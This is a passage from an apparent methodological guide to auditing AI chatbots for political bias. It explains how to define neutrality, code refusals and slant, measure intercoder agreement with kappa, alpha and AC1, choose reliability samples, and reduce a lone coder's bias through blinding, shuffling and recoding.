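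Audits differ on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda counts an answer that discusses abortion without taking a position as a refusal. The same answer would count as neutral in the Chalmers study of Sweden, described below, and could pass on all of OpenAI's axes. Evasive answers also need a category. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and learns only that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. The codebook needs an example like this under the category the auditor chooses for it.

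Technical failures need their own category. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank answers, nearly all because it had reached the length limit. The researchers treated them as missing and reported a refusal rate of 2.9%. If they had counted the blanks as refusals, the rate would have been nearly 10%.

### For or against first, parties second

"Left" and "right" are especially awkward labels outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, avoided them during coding. The team took 97 proposals from popular Swedish voter guides, which match users with parties, and added 10 of its own. It combined the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays and press releases, in neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses.

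A model grader put each response into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. "Pro" means in favour of the proposal as worded, so a coder doesn't need to know which parties support it. The researchers scored the first five categories from +2 to −2 and averaged the scores, reporting refusals separately.

For the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 responses that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times. Its position was therefore:

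$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.459$$

The other five models averaged +0.827. The parties' positions enter the analysis only at this point. The voter guides place the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party at +2, the Liberals at −1, and the other four parties at −2. Those four include the Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. A coder who labelled opposition to the proposal "right-wing" would have misplaced the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest left-wing party.

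On average across the 97 proposals, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but only slightly. Grok was about 0.002 points closer to them than to the conservative Moderates, and no model had statistically significant differences between parties after correction for multiple comparisons. The results for individual issues were much more informative. Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It also strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). It opposed a third legal gender, so it wasn't simply agreeing with every proposal.

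The university announced the results as *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The scoring method may partly explain this result. The voter guides never give a party a zero (neutral), so a model that was neutral on every proposal would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party held the fewest strong positions. GPT is close to this case because most of its responses were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

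The prompts are another weakness. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a case in favour. This may help explain why no model gave mostly con responses to any neutrally framed proposal, though the researchers also point to how they chose and worded the proposals. Two people were due to check 540 of the grader's labels but hadn't finished by the September draft.

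The two-step method still has a big advantage over coding left and right directly. If a party changes its position, the auditor can update the record and recalculate without rereading the answers. The method does require a reliable record of where each party stands. Sweden's voter guides provide one, but many countries may not have an equivalent.

### Can neutrality be defined at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible, because a moderate view is still a political position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully check for neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutral procedures, aims and effects can't all be achieved together. For example, a model could apply one rule to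 both parties and still help one of them more.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is even-handed but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer to users, but it can make weak views look as credible as strong ones, and people disagree about which views are "reasonable".

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, think neutrality can be defined and tested. They divide people by their position on one issue at a time and measure how much each side approves of an answer. They first set aside any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval. If the two sides' approval of the remaining answers was 80% and 40%, 62% and 60%, and 35% and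 75%, the second answer would be the neutral one.

They tried this on 20 issues with 7,434 Americans. The type of answer that most often met the standard gave each side a short paragraph. On average, the two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5%, and readers preferred answers that took their own side by less than 10%. This is good evidence that opponents can agree on what a fair answer looks like, but not that the answer is correct, since both sides could approve of a falsehood. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values, which reduces this problem. Whether an answer meets the standard also depends on whom the auditor surveys and when.

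The two camps disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Fisher also co-wrote *NewsBench*, in which experts give a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality", and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. The two camps still disagree about whether any one standard should be called neutrality, but an auditor can leave that question open by stating which standard the coders used.

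Giving coders a definition of neutrality may change fewer codes than one might expect. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gave its model graders an eight-part definition, then removed it and repeated the grading on 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the labels stayed the same, and only about 4% flipped between favourable and unfavourable. These graders apparently had a similar notion of neutrality already. Human coders with opposing politics might not share one, and in any case readers can't judge a verdict of "biased" without knowing the definition behind it.

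Auditors can also score the same stored answers under several standards, such as "states no opinion", "gives each side a reason" and "favours neither side overall". If the models' ranking changes with the standard, auditors have to name the standard in any headline about which model is most biased.

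## How is agreement between coders measured?

To test a codebook, an auditor has two or more people apply it separately to the same answers, then compares their codes. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, cite a count of 39 statistics for measuring agreement when the categories have no order. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in most other fields. The same codes can score very well on one statistic and very badly on another, so it matters what each one measures.

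### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, *P<sub>o</sub>*, is the number of answers that both coders put in the same category, divided by the number they both coded. It's easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who toss coins to sort answers into two categories will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two coders it is:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \qquad\qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

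Here *p<sub>1k</sub>* is the share of answers that the first coder put in category *k*, and *p<sub>2k</sub>* is the second coder's share. *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement to expect if each coder kept their own totals but assigned the codes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at this chance level and negative for agreement below it. Basic kappa assumes two coders who work independently, and counts every disagreement as equally serious.

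Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between codes given to the same answer. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between codes drawn at random from the pool of all codes, whoever assigned them, so alpha assumes that the coders are interchangeable. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two coders, two categories and no missing codes:

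$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,o}{n_0\,n_1}$$

In this version, *n* is the total number of codes (twice the number of answers), *n<sub>0</sub>* and *n<sub>1</sub>* are the numbers of codes in each category, and *o* is the number of answers on which the coders disagree. The general formula also handles three or more coders and answers that some coders skipped.

Kappa and alpha are usually close, but they differ when one coder is stricter. Suppose a strict coder calls 60 of 100 answers biased and a lenient one calls 30 biased. They agree that 25 are biased and 35 are not. Kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own totals, so some of the difference in strictness doesn't lower the score. An auditor should want that difference to lower the score, since a stricter coder would report more biased answers.

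### The same 92% can mean 0.29 or 0.84

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 answers is even-handed. Here are two possible results:

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "even-handed" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "not" | 2 | 46 |
| First says "even-handed", second says "not" | 4 | 4 |
| First says "not", second says "even-handed" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
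| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the lopsided set, each coder says "even-handed" 94 times and "not" 6 times. So:

$$P_e = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.8872 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.8872}{1 - 0.8872} = 0.29$$

For alpha, there are 200 codes, of which 188 are "even-handed" and 12 are "not":

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{199 \times 8}{188 \times 12} = 0.29$$

In the balanced set, each coder uses each category 50 times, so *P<sub>e</sub>* falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.84. Alpha is 1 − (199 × 8) / (100 × 100), which is also 0.84.

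The lopsided set scores badly because two people labeling answers at random, each calling about 94% of them even-handed, would already agree on 89%. The real coders agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them labeled "not even-handed".

Kappa can fall even further, to zero, when raters agree on nearly every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), an evaluation of models for satellite imagery, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater puts every item in a single category and the other doesn't, because expected agreement then equals observed agreement. The same raters agreed on all 14 models for another attribute, and the paper again reports a kappa of 0.00. Strictly, kappa is undefined in that case, because the formula divides zero by zero when both raters put every item in the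 same category.

### Is the low value a paradox?

Many statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some of them have proposed replacements. The best known is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's objection: kappa-type formulas calculate chance agreement from all the codes, as if the coders had assigned every one at random, when they plainly hadn't. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. With *K* categories, and *π<sub>k</sub>* as the average share of codes in category *k*, the baseline is:

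$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

In the lopsided set, this gives a chance agreement of 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91. In the balanced set, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

The two baselines for the lopsided set, 0.8872 and 0.1128, add up to exactly 1, as they always do when there are two categories and the coders have equal totals. As one category becomes more dominant, kappa's baseline rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, so the two statistics diverge when coders find very few cases of the other.

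*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend AC1 for small, skewed samples. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning against treating AC1 as a corrected kappa, since AC1 uses a different model of chance and so estimates a different quantity.

The argument over alpha has been less polite. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng reviewed 22 statistics and concluded that all of them rest on unrealistic assumptions about how coders behave, and that alpha's are the least realistic. Krippendorff replied that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". In Krippendorff's view, reliability means that the codes can be trusted to tell one answer from another, and codes that are nearly all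 the same give little evidence of this. The critics' rejoinder, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, objects that this redefines reliability to justify alpha. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), from a related exchange, adds that Krippendorff had once used "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms.

Suppose a coder judges any answer correctly 90% of the time. If 50 of 100 answers are truly biased, the coder flags 45 of them and 5 fair ones, so one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 are truly biased, the same coder flags 9 of them and 9 of the 90 fair ones, so half of the flags are wrong. Two such coders, making their mistakes independently, would agree 82% of the time in both cases, but kappa would fall from 0.64 to 0.39. Conry-Murray and colleagues found a similar drop in their simulations, from 0.67 to 0.42, when they changed the mix from 50–50 to 90–10.

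AC1 can also be far too high. Lombard and colleagues give a table in which two coders both say "yes" 81 times, both say "no" once, and disagree on the other 18 items, nine in each direction. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 90% of items without reading them would be expected to produce that table. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78.

For most audits, then, the low value is correct, because the rare category is usually the finding. An auditor who reports that 6% of a model's answers were slanted, and describes those answers, needs coders who agree on which ones they are. In the lopsided set, each coder labels six answers as slanted, but only two answers are on both lists. AC1 and percent agreement are more useful when the auditor claims only that nearly all the answers were even-handed, since both coders' labels support that.

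Auditors can report more than one measure of agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together because most of its items fell into one category. Publishing the table of counts is even better, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. With two coders and two categories, the table has only four numbers.

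### Scales from −3 to +3

Many audits score answers on a scale, say from −3 (strongly left) to +3 (strongly right). Two coders who give an answer +2 and +3 nearly agree, while two who give it −3 and +3 disagree as much as the scale allows. Percent agreement, plain kappa and the basic version of alpha count both cases as one disagreement.

In this invented example, coders B and C each disagree with coder A on four answers out of ten:

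| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Coder B | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Coder C | +3 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −3 |

B and C each agree with A on 60% of the answers, and each has a basic alpha of 0.55 with A. But B is never more than a point away from A, while C has mistaken the strongest left-wing answers for right-wing ones and vice versa.

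Krippendorff's alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. The interval version squares the distance between the two scores, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a six-point gap counts as 36. Interval alpha is 0.94 for A and B, and −0.65 for A and C.

The interval version assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. The ordinal version instead measures the distance between two ranks by how many codes fall between them. Krippendorff's worked example, with four coders and 12 items, gives 0.743 if the numbers are treated only as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced. Averaging scores also assumes even spacing, so the interval version fits an audit that will average them.

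Kappa and AC1 have weighted versions too (the weighted AC1 is called AC2). *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on software privacy, gives the usual quadratic weights, where *s* is a score:

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{s_k - s_l}{s_{max} - s_{min}}\right)^2$$

On a scale from −3 to +3, two coders' scores one point apart get 97% of the credit for an exact match, scores three points apart get 75%, and scores six points apart get none.

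These weights can hide important disagreements if the auditor later divides the scale into categories. The step from 0 to +1 is small, but it decides whether an answer counts as "neutral" or "leans right". If the main result is the share of answers that lean, the auditor should also calculate agreement on whether each answer leans. *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices* (2015) found similar mismatches in two major communication journals. Over 30 years, some of the content analyses that reported reliability had used statistics that didn't suit the type of scale or the number of coders.

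### How many answers should two people code?

In a small audit, two people should code every answer. A second person could have coded all 180 of the Post's answers. Larger audits usually have two people code a sample (double-coding) and then divide up the rest.

Textbooks recommend different percentages for the size of this sample. *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) quotes one recommendation of 5–7% and another of 10–25%. Conry-Murray and colleagues put typical practice at 10–30%. But the precision of the result depends mostly on the number of answers, not on their share of the total. Ten percent of the Post's answers would be 18, which is far too few, while ten percent of the Swedish study's 148,302 responses would be about 14,830, far more than needed. If coders agree on 90% of a random sample, the margin of error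 is about 8 percentage points with 50 answers and 3 with 300. This fits the advice of Lombard and colleagues, who suggest a pilot of about 30 units, then a main test of at least 50 units or 10% of the total, and rarely more than 300.

Two coders can agree on every answer in a small sample and still disagree on some answers outside it. The critic who repeated the Post's audit labelled 30 answers blind and matched the model grader on all of them, but that result is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10%.

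Formal methods can also determine how many units to double-code. Lovejoy and colleagues used one based on the expected level of agreement, the desired confidence and the total number of units, and calculated that they needed to double-code 86 of their 581 articles. Krippendorff's method uses the lowest acceptable alpha and the frequency of the rarest category, which makes it the better choice for most political audits.

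The answers coded twice should be a random sample from the whole coding period, because coders' standards can drift. Using the first hundred answers is worse, especially if the file is sorted by model or topic. But a random sample may include too few answers from rare categories. If a model refuses 2% of the time, a hundred random answers will contain about two refusals, which isn't enough to test whether coders can recognise one. Lovejoy and colleagues report Krippendorff's solution, which is to sample separately from each category.

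An auditor can do this with the first coder's codes, but it can change the agreement figures. Suppose a bigger audit has the same proportions as the lopsided set, and the auditor draws 50 answers that the first coder called "not" and 50 that the first coder called "even-handed". The second coder, judging as before, would agree with the first on only about 65 of the 100. Kappa would stay at 0.29, but AC1 would fall from 0.91 to 0.35, and alpha would fall to 0.22. The auditor should therefore say how the sample was drawn, and shouldn't present the sample's percent agreement as the figure for the whole audit.

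### Putting an interval around alpha

Alpha is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a margin of error, usually calculated with the bootstrap. A computer draws answers at random from the double-coded set, putting each one back, until it has a new set of the same size. It then recalculates alpha and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The auditor can also report how often the recalculated alpha fell below the chosen minimum. If the set includes several runs of one prompt, the computer should draw whole prompts with all their runs, because runs of the same prompt will resemble each other. Free software, such as the R package *krippendorffsalpha*, can calculate alpha for unordered, ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

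A standard large-sample approximation gives a kappa between 0.73 and 0.95 for the balanced set. For the lopsided set, the range is −0.07 to 0.65, so the coders' agreement could be no better than chance or fairly good. Kappa for the lopsided set depends heavily on a few answers. It would have been 0.42 if the coders had agreed on "not" for one more answer, and 0.13 if they had agreed on it for one fewer.

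### Where do 0.667 and 0.80 come from?

Krippendorff's convention is to rely on variables with an alpha above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Researchers generally discard anything lower. By this standard, the kappa of 0.68 that Faulborn's team called "substantial" barely supports a tentative conclusion. The label comes from a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, who applied it to values from 0.61 to 0.80 but gave no evidence for their cut-offs.

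The evidence for Krippendorff's isn't much better. Lacy and colleagues say that there is no definitive answer to what the minimum should be, and that researchers still need to study how reliability affects the validity of conclusions. Krippendorff has called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard" compared with engineering or medicine. Lacy and colleagues also reject the excuse that some variables are hard to code. They have repeatedly got above 0.80 when coding whether a text leans for or against something, a task close to what a political audit requires.

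Lombard and colleagues are more lenient, allowing 0.70 in some exploratory work. In their own study, they accepted a variable if alpha reached 0.70 or percent agreement reached 90%. The lopsided set would pass that test on percent agreement, despite its alpha of 0.29. Krippendorff responded to their article in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), arguing that it showed how many misconceptions about these statistics were circulating.

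A fixed threshold is still useful, mainly because an auditor who sets one in advance can't lower it later. But it's more informative to work out what the coding error does to the result. Random error usually makes differences look smaller than they are. *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research*, a tutorial, uses the standard formula for this:

$$r_{measured} = r_{true} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

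The formula applies when only the coded variable contains error. For example, a true correlation of 0.5 between an answer's slant and its length would be measured as 0.4 if the slant coding had a reliability of 0.64. An auditor can also calculate the main result separately from each coder's codes. If the two results rank the models differently, the coding isn't good enough to rank them, even if alpha is high.

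### One figure for each variable

Audits often code several variables, some of which are easy to agree on. Suppose alpha is 0.99 for whether the model answered, 0.97 for whether it stated an opinion and 0.44 for which side it favoured. The average of 0.80 seems acceptable, but it hides poor agreement on the side favoured, which is the variable readers care about. Lovejoy and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a coefficient for every variable, including any they drop because agreement was too low.

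A single agreement figure can also hide differences within one variable. Artstein, who writes about annotation for language research, recommends breaking agreement down by item, label and coder to see where coders disagree. In the Post's data, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reporter on 178 of 180 answers, and because "left only" and "both" were about equally common, kappa for the whole set is about 0.98. But the reporter labelled 28 of Gemini's answers "both" and only two "left only". If those two were the mismatches, kappa for Gemini alone would be zero. An audit that compares models should therefore check agreement for each model.

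### How to get a flattering kappa

Conry-Murray and colleagues use the term "kappa-hacking" for practices that make agreement look better than it is, and they simulated how well these practices work. In one simulation, run 5,000 times, four mediocre coders applied the same categories. The coders' average agreement, measured with a version of kappa for groups, was 0.64. A researcher who reported only the best-matching pair could show a kappa of 0.70 or more over 30% of the time. With six coders, this rose to 52%.

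This simulation selects the best pair from a group, but retesting one pair until it passes exploits luck in the same way. If two inadequate coders have a 20% chance of passing each test, their chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If they report only the test they passed, readers will think the codebook works.

An auditor can run practice rounds but has to decide beforehand which round is the real test, a step included in the team's preregistration template. The real test has to use answers that weren't used in practice, and the auditor has to publish the result. If they fail and try again, they should report both results.

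Easy categories also inflate kappa. When a quarter of the items were blanks that all the simulated coders marked "missing", kappa rose from 0 to 0.30 for coders who otherwise assigned codes at random, and from 0.37 to 0.55 for mediocre coders using four categories. An auditor could accidentally inflate kappa in this way by leaving in blanks like DeepSeek's in the Swedish study. Removing blanks before calculating agreement prevents this.

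Merging three categories into two had a smaller effect, raising kappa from 0.65 to 0.71. Merging is legitimate if the published results also use the merged categories. Checking kappa partway through made almost no difference on average, but an auditor who stops when kappa happens to be high is again picking the best result.

Coders have to settle their disagreements before the analysis, by talking them through, asking a third person or deferring to an expert. The agreement statistic has to come from the codes they assigned before doing so. A statistic calculated from the settled codes would be misleading because it would always show perfect agreement.

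### What do researchers report?

Studies report less about agreement between coders than they should, even in content analysis, the field that developed these methods. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998 and found that only 69% mentioned intercoder reliability. Of those that did, 41% gave a figure for any specific variable, 7% named kappa as their statistic and 3% named alpha. Thirty-eight percent omitted the size of the reliability sample, and 74% didn't explain how the coders had resolved disagreements.

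For one variable, Lombard's team reported 97% agreement, a Scott's pi of 0.65 and an alpha of −0.006. Scott's pi is an older statistic that pools the coders' totals as alpha does, and the two should be almost identical when there are two coders and unordered categories. The team calculated them with beta versions of two different programs, which may explain the discrepancy. Readers can resolve such discrepancies if the auditor publishes the codes each coder assigned.

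Lovejoy and colleagues covered a longer period, with 581 content analyses from three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010. They found that 24% had no reliability check. The other 441 articles did the following:

| Practice | Share of the 441 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave the number of units in the reliability test | 64% |
| Used a statistic that corrects for chance | 49% |
| Tested a random sample, or every unit | 37% |
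| Explained how they chose the units | 34% |
| Gave a coefficient for every variable | 27% |

The use of coefficients improved over the 26 years, but sampling didn't. Lovejoy and colleagues suggest that textbooks may be partly responsible, since they cover how to choose a coefficient more fully than how to choose the units.

*Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses* extended the count to 672 articles and to 2014. Reporting improved over the whole period but slipped slightly in the most recent years, when alpha also became the most common coefficient. Of the 200 psychology articles from 2020 and 2021 that Conry-Murray and colleagues checked for coding manuals, 79% gave their agreement statistics. Political science has relied on single coders for some of its most widely used data. According to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*,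 nearly every manifesto in the field's main collection was coded only once, by one person.

### Perfect agreement on a bad category

Suppose that, under a codebook, an answer on immigration counts as left-leaning if it contains the word "undocumented" and right-leaning if it contains "illegal". Two coders could easily reach perfect agreement, an alpha of 1.00, but both would record no lean for an answer that argued passionately for open borders without using either word.

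High agreement shows that the coders applied the same rule, but a poor rule is often easier to apply than a good one. The Post's labels, for instance, were very consistent but did not capture any lean in answers that mentioned both sides.

Conry-Murray and colleagues point out that two coders may also agree because they have misunderstood the material in the same way. They propose comparing each coder with an expert, which works when there is a right answer and the expert knows it. Such an expert is harder to find for political slant. Two coders who both hear "gun safety" as a neutral phrase will code it identically, and so will an expert who shares their politics. Adding a coder who hears it as a slogan would lower alpha, but it would show the auditor that people disagree about whether the phrase is neutral, which the auditor could not have learned from the higher alpha.

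## What can an auditor who codes alone do?

An auditor who codes every answer alone can't report how often coders agree. The codes may still be good, as the Washington Post reporter's seem to have been, but nobody can tell how much they reflect the answers rather than the coder. Several remedies exist, and the easiest takes almost no extra work.

### What one set of codes can't reveal

A lone coder can make random slips, such as typing a code into the wrong row. The coder's standard can also drift gradually, so that a phrase that seemed slanted early on seems ordinary by the two-hundredth answer. The coder can also have a consistent personal bias. For example, someone who hears "gun safety" as neutral will probably hear it that way every time.

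Suppose the coder scores answers on a scale from left to right. The score for answer *i* on pass *t* is then:

$$x_{it} = v_i + b + d_t + e_{it}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the score that a correct application of the codebook would give, *b* is the coder's tilt, *d<sub>t</sub>* is how far the coder's standard has drifted, and *e<sub>it</sub>* is a random slip. If the coder scores the same answer again later, the difference between the two scores is:

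$$x_{i2} - x_{i1} = (d_2 - d_1) + (e_{i2} - e_{i1})$$

The tilt is the same in both passes, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Recoding can therefore reveal slips and drift, but a coder with a strong tilt can still give every answer the same code twice. If a second person does the second pass, the difference also includes *b<sub>A</sub>* − *b<sub>B</sub>*, the gap between the two coders' tilts, which is zero if they share a tilt.

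Bias in the coder's scoring distorts a comparison between models less than an assessment of a single model. If the coder scores every answer half a point too far left, the gap between two models' averages stays the same. This holds only if the coder treats every model alike, which is harder when the coder can see which model wrote each answer.

### Hiding the model's name and shuffling the answers

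A short script can replace each model's name with a random label, shuffle the answers and save the key to the labels in a file that the auditor doesn't open until the coding is finished. The auditor should also delete any phrase in which a model names itself and convert the answers to plain text, because someone who uses a model regularly may recognise its formatting.

The name attached to a text can change how people code it. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration from election manifestos, with party labels attached at random. Coders were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration if it was labelled as coming from the Greens. Labels for the populist radical right also shifted the codes, while labels for mainstream parties had no effect. The coders seemed to rely on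 the label when a statement was ambiguous. Grok's link with Elon Musk could plausibly affect coders in the same way, although the experiment didn't involve AI models.

Hiding names doesn't remove the influence of a coder's own politics, though. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands, repeated with 2,000 in the United States. Participants read short statements and said what position the speaker took. Some saw the party's name and others saw only "X". Some statements were clear (immigration "should be made more difficult") and others were vague ("many immigrants are crossing our borders"). Hiding the party did not change the effect of participants' ideology on their answers in either country. In an exploratory analysis, it did help a little with the vague statements. With the party hidden, 80%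 of people read a position into them, compared with 85% when it was shown.

Shuffling the answers before coding them keeps drift in the auditor's standards from distorting the comparison between models. If the auditor codes all of GPT's answers before starting on Grok's, any drift will look like a difference between the two models. A random order spreads the drift about equally across both.

Shuffling also lets the auditor test for drift without extra coding, because the average code shouldn't rise or fall with an answer's position in a random order. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports such a test on crowd workers who rated news articles for bias. Their reading time fell by 41% between the first article and the sixth, but their ratings didn't drift systematically (the correlation with position was 0.008). This is mildly reassuring about short sessions, but it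 is weak evidence about someone who codes hundreds of answers over several weeks.

### Recoding a sample after a delay

Content analysts call a coder's consistency over time intracoder reliability. Lacy and colleagues want researchers to establish it, in addition to agreement between coders, whenever coding runs over an extended period.

The auditor can draw a random sample of coded answers, wait long enough to forget their codes, and code them again in a new order without looking at the original codes. A few weeks is probably better than a few days, because a coder who remembers the original code will tend to repeat it.

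The direction of the changes helps separate slips from drift. Suppose the auditor recodes 50 answers and changes nine of them. If five move left and four move right, slips or hard cases are the likely cause. If eight move left and one moves right, the auditor's standard has probably drifted, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

If coders fail a reliability check, Lacy and colleagues advise having new people recode the material, because the original coders' new decisions would not be independent of their earlier ones. An auditor who codes alone may not have anyone else, but can at least publish both sets of their own codes and check whether the main result is the same with each.

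Recoding takes no one else's time, but it can't detect a political tilt in the auditor's own coding, however long the delay. It also can't show whether other people would understand the codebook, because the auditor may be applying unwritten rules that they will remember on the second pass.

### A second coder for a random sample

Asking someone else to code even a modest random sample is a big improvement over coding alone. The second coder has only the written codebook, so their disagreements with the auditor reveal rules the auditor never wrote down, as well as mistakes. They also reveal any difference in political tilt between the two coders.

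If two coders disagree, though, the auditor can't tell which of them codes unusually. Lacy and colleagues prefer three or more, because comparing each pair makes it easier to find the source of the disagreement.

The auditor then has to choose a final code for each disputed answer. Lacy and colleagues recommend choosing at random between the codes that the coders gave. If the coders instead talk it over, or the codebook's author decides, someone's personal leaning affects the data by an unknown amount. The risk seems especially high when the second coder is the auditor's friend or employee and likely to defer to the auditor.

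Two coders with the same politics can also overlook the same things, a problem that van der Velden and colleagues call "annotator sample bias". They point out that researchers often take their reference codes from a few experts who study or work at universities. A journalist who asks a colleague in the same newsroom to code may have the same problem.

### Two coders with opposing politics

The obvious remedy for a coder's political bias is to choose coders who disagree about politics. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) argue for mixing viewpoints when crowds judge political posts, in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*. If a Democrat and a Republican separately call the same answer one-sided, readers have less reason to attribute that judgment to the coder's politics.

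A coder's party is only a rough guide to their views on an issue. When Stray and colleagues asked Americans for their positions on four issues each, many weren't consistently liberal or conservative. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the left–right divide. An auditor should therefore ask potential coders where they stand on each issue in the audit, and make sure both sides of each issue have a coder. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* recommends collecting information about coders for any coding task, because their identities may systematically affect their codes.

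Van der Velden and colleagues found that coders' politics made surprisingly little difference. People nearly always coded the clear statements correctly, whatever their distance from the party. Ideology had small effects on the vague statements, and they ran in opposite directions. In the Netherlands, people far from the party were about ten percentage points more likely to be right than people close to it. In the United States, under a looser scoring rule, they were about five points less likely to be right. But participants only had to say what position a party took. A coder's own views could matter more when deciding whether a chatbot's answer is fair.

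The auditor should publish each coder's results separately before combining them. A ranking of models that holds for both coders is much more convincing than one that appears only in their average. The average may also be wrong, since one coder may be much further from a correct reading than the other. One conservative can't represent conservatives in general, so a gap between two coders could come from their personalities or how carefully they read, rather than their politics.

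A cheaper option is to ask each coder for a second code, predicting how someone on the other side would judge the answer. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) studies this technique, called vicarious annotation. A lone auditor could also use it, and it might flag answers that need another reader, but it records only the auditor's guess about what opponents think.

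### Asking the public

The most expensive remedy is a panel large enough to show how whole groups of people read the answers. The main example is the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall behind the Polarization Research Lab's dashboard. In that study, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments covering 30 topics and 24 models from eight companies. That is 18 assessments per person and about 250 for each combination of model and topic, whereas in the Post's audit one person labelled each answer.

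Respondents judged whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, without knowing which company's model had written it. The researchers averaged these judgments to score the models.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly every model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so respondents weren't simply calling every model left-wing.

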